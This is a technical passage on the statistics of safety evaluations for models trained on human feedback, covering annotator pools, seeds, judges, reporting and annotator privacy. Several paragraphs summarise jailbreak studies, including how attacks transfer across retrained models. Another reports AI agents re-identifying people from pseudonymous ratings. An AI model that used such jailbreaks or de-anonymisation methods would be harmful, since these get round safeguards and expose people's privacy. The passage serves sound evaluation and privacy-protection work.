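Researchers have applied this kind of planning more fully to model judges, which cost much less to vary than annotator pools. Messing analysed 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges and several wordings of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average rating. Interactions between judges and items or wordings accounted for another 29 per cent, while wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5 per cent.

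Going from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Keeping three judges but using five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5 per cent. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a judge, questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, so adding questions was the right first step.

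The limit that Anand found on the reliability of a single judge, however many questions the test contains, is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{system}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{system}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{system} \times \text{judge}}^2}$$

The second term in the denominator comes from judges ranking the systems differently. On MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included a weak one and an outdated one, and 0.80 for the six current models alone. The best plan for 120 gradings was four judges and 30 questions, and for 1,080 gradings it was ten judges and 108 questions. In both plans, each judge grades each answer once.

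Judges disagreed much less when they chose between two responses than when they scored each one. The limit rose to 0.99, although the response shown first had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points. Preference datasets also use comparisons, so this is mildly reassuring about human annotators, but the experiment had only four model judges and 11 systems in its final analysis.

The same kind of limit applies to annotator pools, and people may disagree more than models do. Anand reanalysed an older summarisation dataset, comparing disagreement about which systems were better with the real differences between those systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowdworkers.

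The parallel is weaker for repeated runs. Asking a judge to grade an answer again changes the grade little, so Messing, Anand and Kishore all found repeats a poor use of money. A new training seed, however, produces a different model, and in Sahu and Pandey's website tasks, retraining on the same data sometimes mattered more than new data. A judge also scores a finished model directly, while an annotator's preferences affect a model through training, which can exaggerate or weaken them. The shares measured for judges therefore can't replace a pilot with real annotator pools.

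## What annotator variance means for safety evaluations

A model's harmful-response rate depends on the test as well as on the training. The training annotators and the training seed can change the score only if the laboratory retrains the model. Every test also adds variation, because the model samples new responses and a person or another model judges which of them are harmful.

| Source | How to measure it | Can it change the score of an existing model? |
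|---|---|---|
| Training annotators | Retrain on another pool's labels | No |
| Training seed | Retrain on the same labels | No |
| Sampled responses | Test the same model again | Yes |
| Judge | Have someone else judge the same responses | Yes |

The choice of test prompts can also affect the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant for the fixed set but not for the wider population. The usual standard error (the standard deviation across questions divided by the square root of their number) is appropriate for the wider population but too large for the fixed set. In either case, it doesn't include the variation from changing the judge or retraining the model.

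### How far a new seed moves a safety score

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured seed variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public sets of general questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination. They gave every model 440 unsafe requests and used another model to count how many it fulfilled. The range of 0.73 to 0.82 mentioned earlier is the share fulfilled by Llama models that differed only in seed, after four passes through the Dolly dataset. This was ordinary instruction fine-tuning, so the range doesn't show how much results would vary between seeds in preference training.

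Part of the range comes from randomness in the models' answers during the test, because they were sampled at temperature 0.7. With 440 prompts, sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.02, and five scores with that standard deviation would typically span about 0.046, half the observed range. That range was also the most extreme among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the main conclusion did not depend on the seed.

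When Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones Llama wrote, the fine-tuned Llama models were much less harmful. This is a little like changing the annotators while keeping the items, although the models' own answers also gave them less new to learn.

Some safety measures vary more between seeds than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trains models to refuse more selectively, compared two seeds for each of three training recipes. The harmful-response rate differed by at most 0.023 between seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless prompts that sound dangerous differed by up to 0.080.

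The largest breakdown of retraining variance for a safety score comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text, then gave every model the same safety training, including DPO, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

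The text collection accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the safety-training seed for 19 per cent. These shares are imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 11 to 37 per cent for the seed. All the models learned from the same preference data, so the breakdown leaves out variance due to annotators. Varying the annotator pool would add another component and reduce all three shares.

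A single model gave a poor estimate for its text collection, with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections using one model from each, 23.4 per cent of the comparisons ranked the collections in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per collection.

### Refusals that change between samples

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18 to 28 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label.

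Many of these changes involved partial help. The average was 24.9 per cent with three labels, but fell to 17.8 per cent when Larsen counted partial help as compliance and to 11.4 per cent when he counted it as refusal. The topic also mattered. In a closer study of one Llama model, 89 per cent of the 112 copyright-related requests were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

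The judge caused some of the changes. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. For Llama, this happened with one prompt out of 643.

The overall rate of harmful responses can be fairly stable even when many individual verdicts change. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, 820 never produce a harmful response, 60 always do and 120 do so half the time. The expected rate is 12 per cent. If a laboratory tests the model twice, about 60 verdicts (6 per cent) will differ between the tests. But changes in one direction mostly cancel changes in the other, so the rate has a standard deviation of only √(120 × 0.25)/1,000, or 0.55 percentage points.

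*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found partial cancellation of this kind in repeated tests where the models always chose the most probable next word. Between 1.0 and 4.3 per cent of the verdicts changed. Most of the changes cancelled out, but the "harm gap", one of the study's safety measures, still moved by 0.01 to 0.06 between repeats. The paper reports that range as the limit of its test's resolution, which is more informative than reporting a single run.

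The number of samples a laboratory needs depends on the claim it is testing. One response to each of many prompts often works well for estimating an average rate, but testing a claim that the model will not answer a particular dangerous request requires many responses to that request. If the model complies 5 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 samples will include no harmful answer, and the laboratory would need 59 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

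### Who decides what counts as harmful

Changing the judge can affect a safety evaluation's result more than sampling new responses does. In Messing's safety analysis, described earlier, the choice of model judge was the largest source of variance in the average rating. About 94 per cent of the responses were safe, and the judges disagreed mostly on the rest, which were borderline.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that the tested model had a larger effect than either the judge or the auditor, the model that runs the test. This seems to contradict Messing, but Messing measured uncertainty in an average rating, while this study included differences between the tested models. Some of those models also had their refusals deliberately removed, which made them easy to tell apart. When the comparison included only three safety-trained models, the lower confidence limit for the tested model's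 effect (0.808) was slightly below the upper limit for the auditor's (0.812) and only just above the upper limit for the judge's (0.783). Two models trained on labels from different annotator pools will usually be alike in most respects, so the judge could matter a great deal when a laboratory compares them.

A judge that gives the same answer twice can still be wrong. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test that combines images and text, ran its model judge three times on identical responses and found very little variation for most models. This rules out one source of noise but does not show that another judge would agree. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) uses a better design for studying the effects of the judge's instructions. It gives a single judge model twelve wordings of the instructions and compares three judge models in a separate analysis.

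Chang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found that it had missed many refusals. The judge's labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8 per cent, but the corrected figure was 27.8 per cent. Repeating the test would not have revealed this error. The two people who labelled the responses also disagreed on some of them, with a Cohen's κ of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

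Even a good judge can distort a low rate. Suppose a model's true harmful-response rate is 11 per cent, and the judge recognises 95 per cent of harmful responses but also flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The measured rate will be

$$0.95 \times 11 + 0.05 \times 89 = 14.9$$

per cent. The judge misses few harmful responses, but harmless ones are so much more common that the false alarms add about 4.5 points. More prompts would make the 14.9 more precise without bringing it closer to 11.

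When people are the judges, the question they are asked also matters. Ouyang and colleagues first asked annotators whether a response was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the response. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. These questions may reduce disagreement, but a low score on them doesn't rule out other kinds of harm.

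### When the same pool trains and tests the model

Suppose a pool of annotators tends to rate any response with a warning as safe. A model trained on their labels will learn to add warnings. If the same people then test the model, they will probably rate its responses as safe, including some that contain dangerous instructions.

A laboratory can detect this error by having two annotator pools each judge the models trained on their own labels and those trained on the other pool's labels. The following harmful-response rates, in per cent, are invented.

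| | Judged by pool A | Judged by pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pool A's labels | 5 | 9 |
| Trained on pool B's labels | 10 | 6 |

Both pools find an average of 7.5 per cent of responses harmful, so neither is stricter overall. But each finds fewer harmful responses from the model trained on its own labels. The average is 5.5 per cent when the same pool is used for training and testing, and 9.5 per cent when different pools are used. If one laboratory used only pool A and another used only pool B, they would report 5 and 6 per cent, and their results would seem to replicate. Agreement between laboratories is therefore weak evidence of safety if each used a single pool for both training and testing.

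*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same annotators who trained it. A good score from them shows that the model has learned to satisfy them, but not that their judgments reflect what the developers care about. In that study, annotators preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people, although the model mostly copied sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some annotators used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time but with the annotators only 46 per cent of the time.

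Models used as judges can show the same kind of bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate "student" model on each set of answers, then used the three original models to judge comparisons between the students. For each pair of students, they compared each student's win rate under its own judge, the model that had written its training answers, with its average win rate under the pair's two judges. In pairs that involved Gemini, the win rate under a student's own judge was 16 to 28 per cent higher than that average. For example, if each student won 62 per cent of comparisons under its own judge and 38 per cent under the other, the figure would be 24 per cent, because 62 is 24 per cent higher than the average of 50.

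For GPT-4o and Llama, the excess was between −0.1 and 1.7 per cent. Those two judges could still be biased, because shared tastes would produce the same result. The students also learned from complete answers, which contain more of a model's style than preference labels do, so preference training may produce a smaller effect.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained models on questions written by one set of people and tested them on questions written by others. On one dataset, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the questions. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On two of the three datasets, adding some of a new writer's questions to the training data quickly raised accuracy on that person's remaining questions, so those questions weren't simply harder. Choosing between two responses reveals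 less about the annotator than writing a question does, so these figures don't carry over to preference data, but the paper's recommendation to use different people for training and testing still applies.

Ouyang and colleagues followed this practice in part of their evaluation. Their separate test annotators came from the same vendors as the training annotators but took no screening test, so the check covers new individuals and a small change in recruitment. It provides less evidence about people from an entirely different population. Using a model as the judge doesn't guarantee independence either, since Jha found that model judges can agree more with one human pool than with another.

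### Keeping each test annotator's ratings together

The simulated comparison of two models by Pandita and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows why a laboratory should keep each test annotator's ratings together. It used DICES, in which the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. With a budget of 5,000 ratings and 40 annotators, the simulation had six steps:

1. Draw 125 conversations at random, with replacement.
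2. Draw 40 annotators, also with replacement, and take each person's ratings of all 125 conversations. These become the reference labels.
3. Draw annotators again for the same conversations, and use their ratings as the output of model A. Do the same for model B, but randomly change some of its ratings to make it worse.
4. Score both models against the reference labels and record the difference.
5. Repeat the procedure 1,000 times. Then run it again with the outputs of A and B randomly mixed, so that neither model is really better.
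6. Calculate the *p*-value from how often the differences between the mixed models exceed those between the original ones.

The alternative method has the simulation draw 40 ratings separately for each conversation, ignoring who gave them. Ratings from strict annotators are then spread across different conversations, and their effects largely cancel. When the simulation instead keeps each annotator's ratings together, a draw with several strict annotators shifts the verdicts on all 125 conversations in the same direction.

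When accuracy was the measure and the simulation changed 30 per cent of model B's ratings, keeping annotators intact rather than drawing ratings separately raised the *p*-value from 0.019 to 0.045. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the conclusion would be the same. With only 20 per cent of the ratings changed, drawing ratings separately gave a significant result with 25,000 ratings, but keeping annotators intact did not give one even with 50,000, the study's largest budget. A laboratory that ignored annotator identity could wrongly conclude that 25,000 ratings were enough.

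In the second dataset, of toxic comments, each group of annotators instead rated a batch of 20 comments, so the simulation drew batches first, then comments within each batch, and then annotators who had rated that batch. With this sampling, the accuracy measure needed five times as many ratings, as mentioned earlier. Three of the other seven measures also needed five times as many, and three more needed twice as many.

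These experiments concern the people who test a model, not those who label its training data. Pandita and colleagues simulated the two models from existing ratings and did not train any. For a real safety test, a laboratory can similarly resample the prompts and test annotators, keeping each annotator's verdicts together, and recalculate the harmful-response rate each time. The spread of those rates shows how much the result might vary with other prompts and test annotators for the same model.

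### Will the model stay below 15 per cent?

Suppose a laboratory will not release a model with a harmful-response rate above 15 per cent. In the earlier table of four pools and three seeds, the runs on pool 1's labels had rates of 10, 11 and 12 per cent, with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1. The limit is four standard deviations above the mean. If the rates of further runs follow a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the chance that another seed will exceed the limit is about 0.003 per cent.

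That figure applies only to pool 1's labels. For a new pool and a new seed, the mean is 12 per cent and the variance is 7.17, the sum of all three components. The standard deviation is 2.68, so the 15 per cent limit is 1.12 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about 13 per cent. None of the twelve runs in the table exceeded the limit, but three were exactly at it.

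Both calculations treat the means and variances as known, although they are estimated from a handful of runs. The last column of the next table accounts for this by using Student's *t* distribution, which is an approximation in the second row.

| What changes in the next training run | Mean and standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 15 per cent | Chance after allowing for few runs |
|---|---|---|---|
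| The seed, with pool 1's labels | 11 and 1 | 0.003% | 3.7% |
| The pool and the seed | 12 and 2.68 | 13% | 18–19% |

The tiny figure for pool 1 was mostly false precision, because three runs cannot show that a result four standard deviations away is nearly impossible. A new pool still carries about five times the risk of a new seed.

The 95 per cent interval for the variance between pools was about 1.6 to 83, which puts the chance of exceeding the limit anywhere from 4 to 37 per cent. At the upper end, the normal distribution would give almost one model in ten a harmful-response rate below zero, so it can't describe the rates well. It can also understate the chance of exceeding the limit. If one run in 50 loses its safety training altogether, that chance is at least 2 per cent, whatever the standard deviation of the other runs.

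### When testing one model is enough

Now suppose the laboratory wants to release the model trained on pool 1's labels with seed 2, which had a rate of 11 per cent. If the test used 1,000 prompts, the 95 per cent interval is about ±1.9 percentage points, so its upper end is still below 15 per cent. The 13 per cent risk for a new pool doesn't matter for this decision, because users will get this model, not a retrained one.

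Testing the model itself is therefore enough to decide whether to release it, provided the test resembles how people will use it. The laboratory should test the final version at the temperatures available to users, with prompts like theirs, and with judges other than the training annotators. If one of the judges is a model, the laboratory should also check its judgments against human labels, since an error of a few points could change the decision.

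If the laboratory trained several models and chose the one with the lowest measured rate, it needs to test that model again on new prompts. Suppose ten models all have a true rate of 12 per cent and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 10.5 per cent on average. If the models' true rates differ, choosing the lowest measured rate tends to produce a safer model, but that first measurement will still usually be too low.

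A claim about a training method needs to be tested by retraining the model when other people will rely on the claim to train their own models. People who adopt a new safety method from a paper will use their own seeds and often their own annotators. The same applies if a regulator approves a training procedure in advance instead of testing each model. In both cases, the evidence should come from several annotator pools, because models trained on different groups' ratings can behave differently.

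A company that collects new labels and retrains every few months is in between. It can decide whether to release each version by testing it, without knowing the variance between pools. But it needs to know that variance to plan ahead. If each version has a 13 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, roughly one in eight would fail, and the company would have to allow time to train a replacement.

A company should also search each new version of its model for weaknesses again. Chang and colleagues tested 91 jailbreak templates on pairs of models. When the two models had different safety-training seeds, the same template was the most effective on both in 67 per cent of pairs. When they came from different pretraining runs on the same text, the figure was 27 per cent. The study did not test a change of annotators, so a company that makes one should not assume that the attacks that worked best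 on the previous version still do.

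## Writing the variance report and checking someone else's

A paper about a model trained on human feedback should tell readers which changes its error bars cover. Most studies can do this in seven steps:

1. State the claim in a sentence that says what may change when someone repeats the study, such as the seed, the annotators or the vendor.
2. Describe how the laboratory recruited and screened the annotators, and print their instructions in full. Give the number of annotators in each pool and the share of labels from the busiest few, since both affect the effective number of annotators.
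3. List what the seed controlled. "Three seeds" could mean three complete trainings or three policies that share one reward model.
4. Give the number of pools, the number of seeds and the number of runs for each combination. "Twelve runs" could mean twelve seeds on one pool's labels or one seed on each of twelve pools' labels.
5. Publish the outcome of every run, including failed ones, with its pool and seed.
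6. Give the variance components with their intervals.
7. List what did not vary, such as the vendor, the items, the base model and the judge.

The fifth step is the most useful because a table with one row per run lets readers recalculate the averages and variance components. The earlier hand calculation needs a result for every combination of pool and seed. If some results are missing, the laboratory can fit a linear mixed-effects model, which *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* applies to the scores of machine-learning systems.

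A paper that compares two methods should publish the difference for each pool and seed. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating how likely one method is to beat the other in a single run, as well as comparing averages. In the earlier table of differences, method B had a lower harmful-response rate than method A in eleven of the twelve pairs and tied in the other.

### A report for four pools and three seeds

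A laboratory could report the earlier four-pool table as follows. The rates are the same as before, and the other details are also invented.

> We estimate the harmful-response rate of models trained with this recipe when new annotators from the same vendor supply the labels. The vendor hired four separate pools of 40 annotators, using the same screening test and instructions for each (both in the appendix). Each pool labelled the same 4,000 items once, and its four busiest members supplied 15 to 22 per cent of its labels. We trained twelve models, one for each combination of the four pools and three seeds. The seed set the initial weights of the reward model's output layer, the order of the data and the responses sampled during training. The average rate was 12 per cent (95 per cent interval 8 to 16), and single runs ranged from 8 to 15 per cent. The variance in squared percentage points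 was 5.7 between pools (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 83), 0.5 between seeds (0 to 29) and 1.0 for the residual (0.4 to 4.8), which includes test noise and any interaction between pool and seed. We would expect one further model, trained with a new pool and a new seed, to have a rate between about 4 and 20 per cent. We did not vary the vendor, instructions, items, base model, training settings, test prompts or judge. The supplement lists the result of every run.

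The range of 8 to 16 per cent is for the average over many pools and seeds. A second laboratory that plans to train one model needs a wider range. The variance of a single new result is 7.17, and the uncertainty in the average adds 1.67, for a total of 8.83. The standard deviation is 2.97 points, and the multiplier from Student's *t* distribution is about 2.8.

### A report for one pool and three seeds

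Many laboratories have labels from only one pool. If the laboratory had hired only pool 1, it could write:

> We trained three models on one set of labels, changing only the seed. Their harmful-response rates were 10, 11 and 12 per cent, with a mean of 11 (95 per cent interval 8.5 to 13.5) and a standard deviation of 1 point. The labels came from 40 annotators hired by one vendor, using one screening test and one set of instructions. The interval covers changes in the seed and in the responses sampled during the test, but not a change of annotators, which we did not measure and which could have a larger effect than the seed. We therefore claim only that this recipe gives a rate of about 11 per cent on these labels. A laboratory that collects new labels may get a rate outside our interval.

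The warning would be justified here, because two of the other three pools in the table had average rates of 14 per cent.

The laboratory can't estimate the variance between annotator pools from its own runs, but it can show how much that variance might matter. If the standard deviation between pools were 2 points, the standard error for a claim about new pools would be √(4 + 1/3), or 2.1 points, instead of 0.58. The paper should say that the 2 points are an assumption.

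### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign in the paper | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the spread between seeds as general reproducibility | "Robust" or "reproducible" beside a ± over seeds, with only one round of labelling | Limit the claim to these labels |
| Counting labels as independent | An interval that depends on the number of labels but not on the number of annotators | Recalculate with each person's labels kept together |
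| Giving each pool a different seed and crediting the difference to the pool | One run per pool, with a different seed for each | Train on every pool's labels with the same seeds |
| Comparing groups that labelled different items | The groups' item counts add up to the size of the whole dataset | Use only shared items, or collect labels on them |
| Counting checkpoints of one run as several runs | Results listed by training step, or an average over "the last three checkpoints" | Report one run, and train more |
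| Merging annotators' labels before release | One label or vote share per item, and no annotator column | Ask the laboratory for the individual labels |

A reader can often check for the second error with a calculator. For a share *p* based on *N* labels, the 95 per cent interval is about ±1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) if the labels are independent. If a paper's interval matches this formula, as the ±1.5 points did in the earlier example of 4,000 labels from 40 people, it does not account for the correlation between labels from the same person.

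For the third error, suppose the two pools are interchangeable and retraining has a variance of 1.5, as in the four-pool example. With one run per pool and different seeds, the difference between the pools would have a standard deviation of √3, or 1.7 points, so a gap of 3 points would be unremarkable. Shared seeds remove the seed's average effect but not the residual, so each pool also needs several runs. If the paper attributes the gap to a trait such as gender, it also needs a random-split control. Different seeds are fine if the paper reports only the total variation and does not attribute all of it to annotators.

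Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Those saved 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the way through a run share their initial weights and most of their training, so they usually differ much less than separate runs. A very small spread is another reason to check whether a paper's reported runs are checkpoints from a single run.

Merging annotators' labels can hide a large minority who disagree. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each annotator's labels with the majority label in an emotion dataset. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators agreed poorly with the majority (Cohen's κ below 0.3). Vote shares alone would not show whether the same people were in the minority each time. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously.

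### Protecting annotators' privacy

With persistent pseudonyms, anyone who identifies the person behind a single label also learns what that person chose on every other item.

The pseudonym should not be the identifier from the crowdsourcing platform. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) warns that an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker ID also identifies the person's account on other Amazon sites, so a web search for it can lead to their product reviews and then to their name. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), which presents a dataset of judgments about faces, replaced these IDs with random ones.

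A one-way hash, which turns an ID into a scrambled code, is less safe. Unless the laboratory used a secret key, anyone with a list of worker IDs can hash them and look for matches. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors fill in when submitting papers on language processing, still gives hashing as an example of anonymisation.

Even when annotators are given random pseudonyms, their labels can help identify them. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested this with Netflix film ratings. They gave an AI agent a few of one person's ratings, with slightly altered scores and dates, and asked it to find that person's record among 1,000 pseudonymous ones. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for Claude 4.5 and 56 per cent for an older matching algorithm designed for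 the task. With eight ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

Preference labels are usually harder to match to a person than the Netflix records were, because an outsider seldom knows any of an annotator's choices. The Netflix records also showed which films each person had rated, but if every annotator labels the same items, only their choices can distinguish them. Two choices between A and B divide people into at most four groups, but twenty allow about a million combinations, so a vendor or another dataset with the same annotators could supply enough information for a match.

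Text carries a higher risk of re-identification. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave an agent with web access 40 anonymised search histories, each selected because it repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The researchers confirmed ten of the identities the agent proposed. Datasets in which annotators write their own prompts, such as PRISM, need a check for this kind of detail.

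Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) point out in *CrowdWorkSheets* that demographic information adds to the risk of re-identification. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) describes three dangers from European guidance that a laboratory can check for before release. Someone might isolate one person's records, link them to records elsewhere, or deduce a hidden attribute from the published ones. If a pool contains only one woman over 65, for example, anyone who knows she took part can identify all her labels. Wider age bands may fix this. The laboratory also rarely needs to publish exact dates, since an audit for fatigue can use item order and the minutes since the session began.

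Another approach avoids identifiers. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts ratings from demographic and survey answers without linking each person's responses. This may be enough for prediction, but not for correcting error bars.

| What the laboratory shares | What other researchers can do | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels, in public | Study annotator effects and retrain on new groups | Anyone can try to identify people, and the laboratory cannot recall the data |
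| Individual labels, for approved researchers | The same, after applying | A leak or misuse by someone with access |
| Variance components and the outcome of every run | Check the calculations and combine them with other studies | Low, if every pool is large |
| Outcomes of models retrained on resampled annotators | Estimate how much the result depends on individual annotators | Low, if the laboratory does not list who was in each resample |

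The last two options protect annotators best, but they prevent outsiders from testing a different grouping or looking for errors in the labels. Most laboratories can publish the outcome of every run. They can also publish pseudonymous labels if the annotators agreed and the checks found no serious risk, and restrict demographics and free text to approved researchers.

Díaz and colleagues also ask whether annotators can withdraw their data. To allow this, the laboratory has to keep a private list that links people to pseudonyms, store it separately and limit who can see it. It should also number each version of the dataset, because removing one person's labels changes what the next model learns.

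### What checklists already require

The NeurIPS paper checklist asks for the "factors of variability" behind each error bar. It also requires authors to state whether the bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, and to explain how they calculated it. ACL Rolling Review asks whether a result is "the max, mean, etc. or just a single run". The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for "the exact number of training and evaluation runs", which NeurIPS does not request directly.

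In their checklists, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both ask authors for the annotators' instructions and pay. ACL Rolling Review also asks how authors recruited the annotators, and for the annotators' "basic demographic and geographic characteristics". Neither asks how many annotators there were, how many labels each supplied, or whether other annotators would have changed the result.

Authors can complete a checklist without including the information it covers, because they can answer "no" if they give a reason. NeurIPS accepts the cost of computing as a reason for leaving out error bars. It publishes the checklist with the paper, so readers can look up the explanation.

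Requirements for datasets are more detailed. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submitted to that track must come with information about its limitations, biases and origins. This information goes into a Croissant file, a standard machine-readable description. According to the NeurIPS hosting guidelines (2026), it should cover the instructions to annotators, quality control and "inter-annotator agreement scores where available". Submissions that leave out required fields can be rejected. In the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for preparing the file, NeurIPS also asks about the crowdsourcing platform, screening and pay.

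These dataset rules don't apply to a paper that trains on private labels and contributes only a method or a model. If all its labels came from one annotator pool, a good place to say so is the answer to the limitations question in the main NeurIPS checklist, which covers whether the approach was tested on only "a few datasets or with a few runs".
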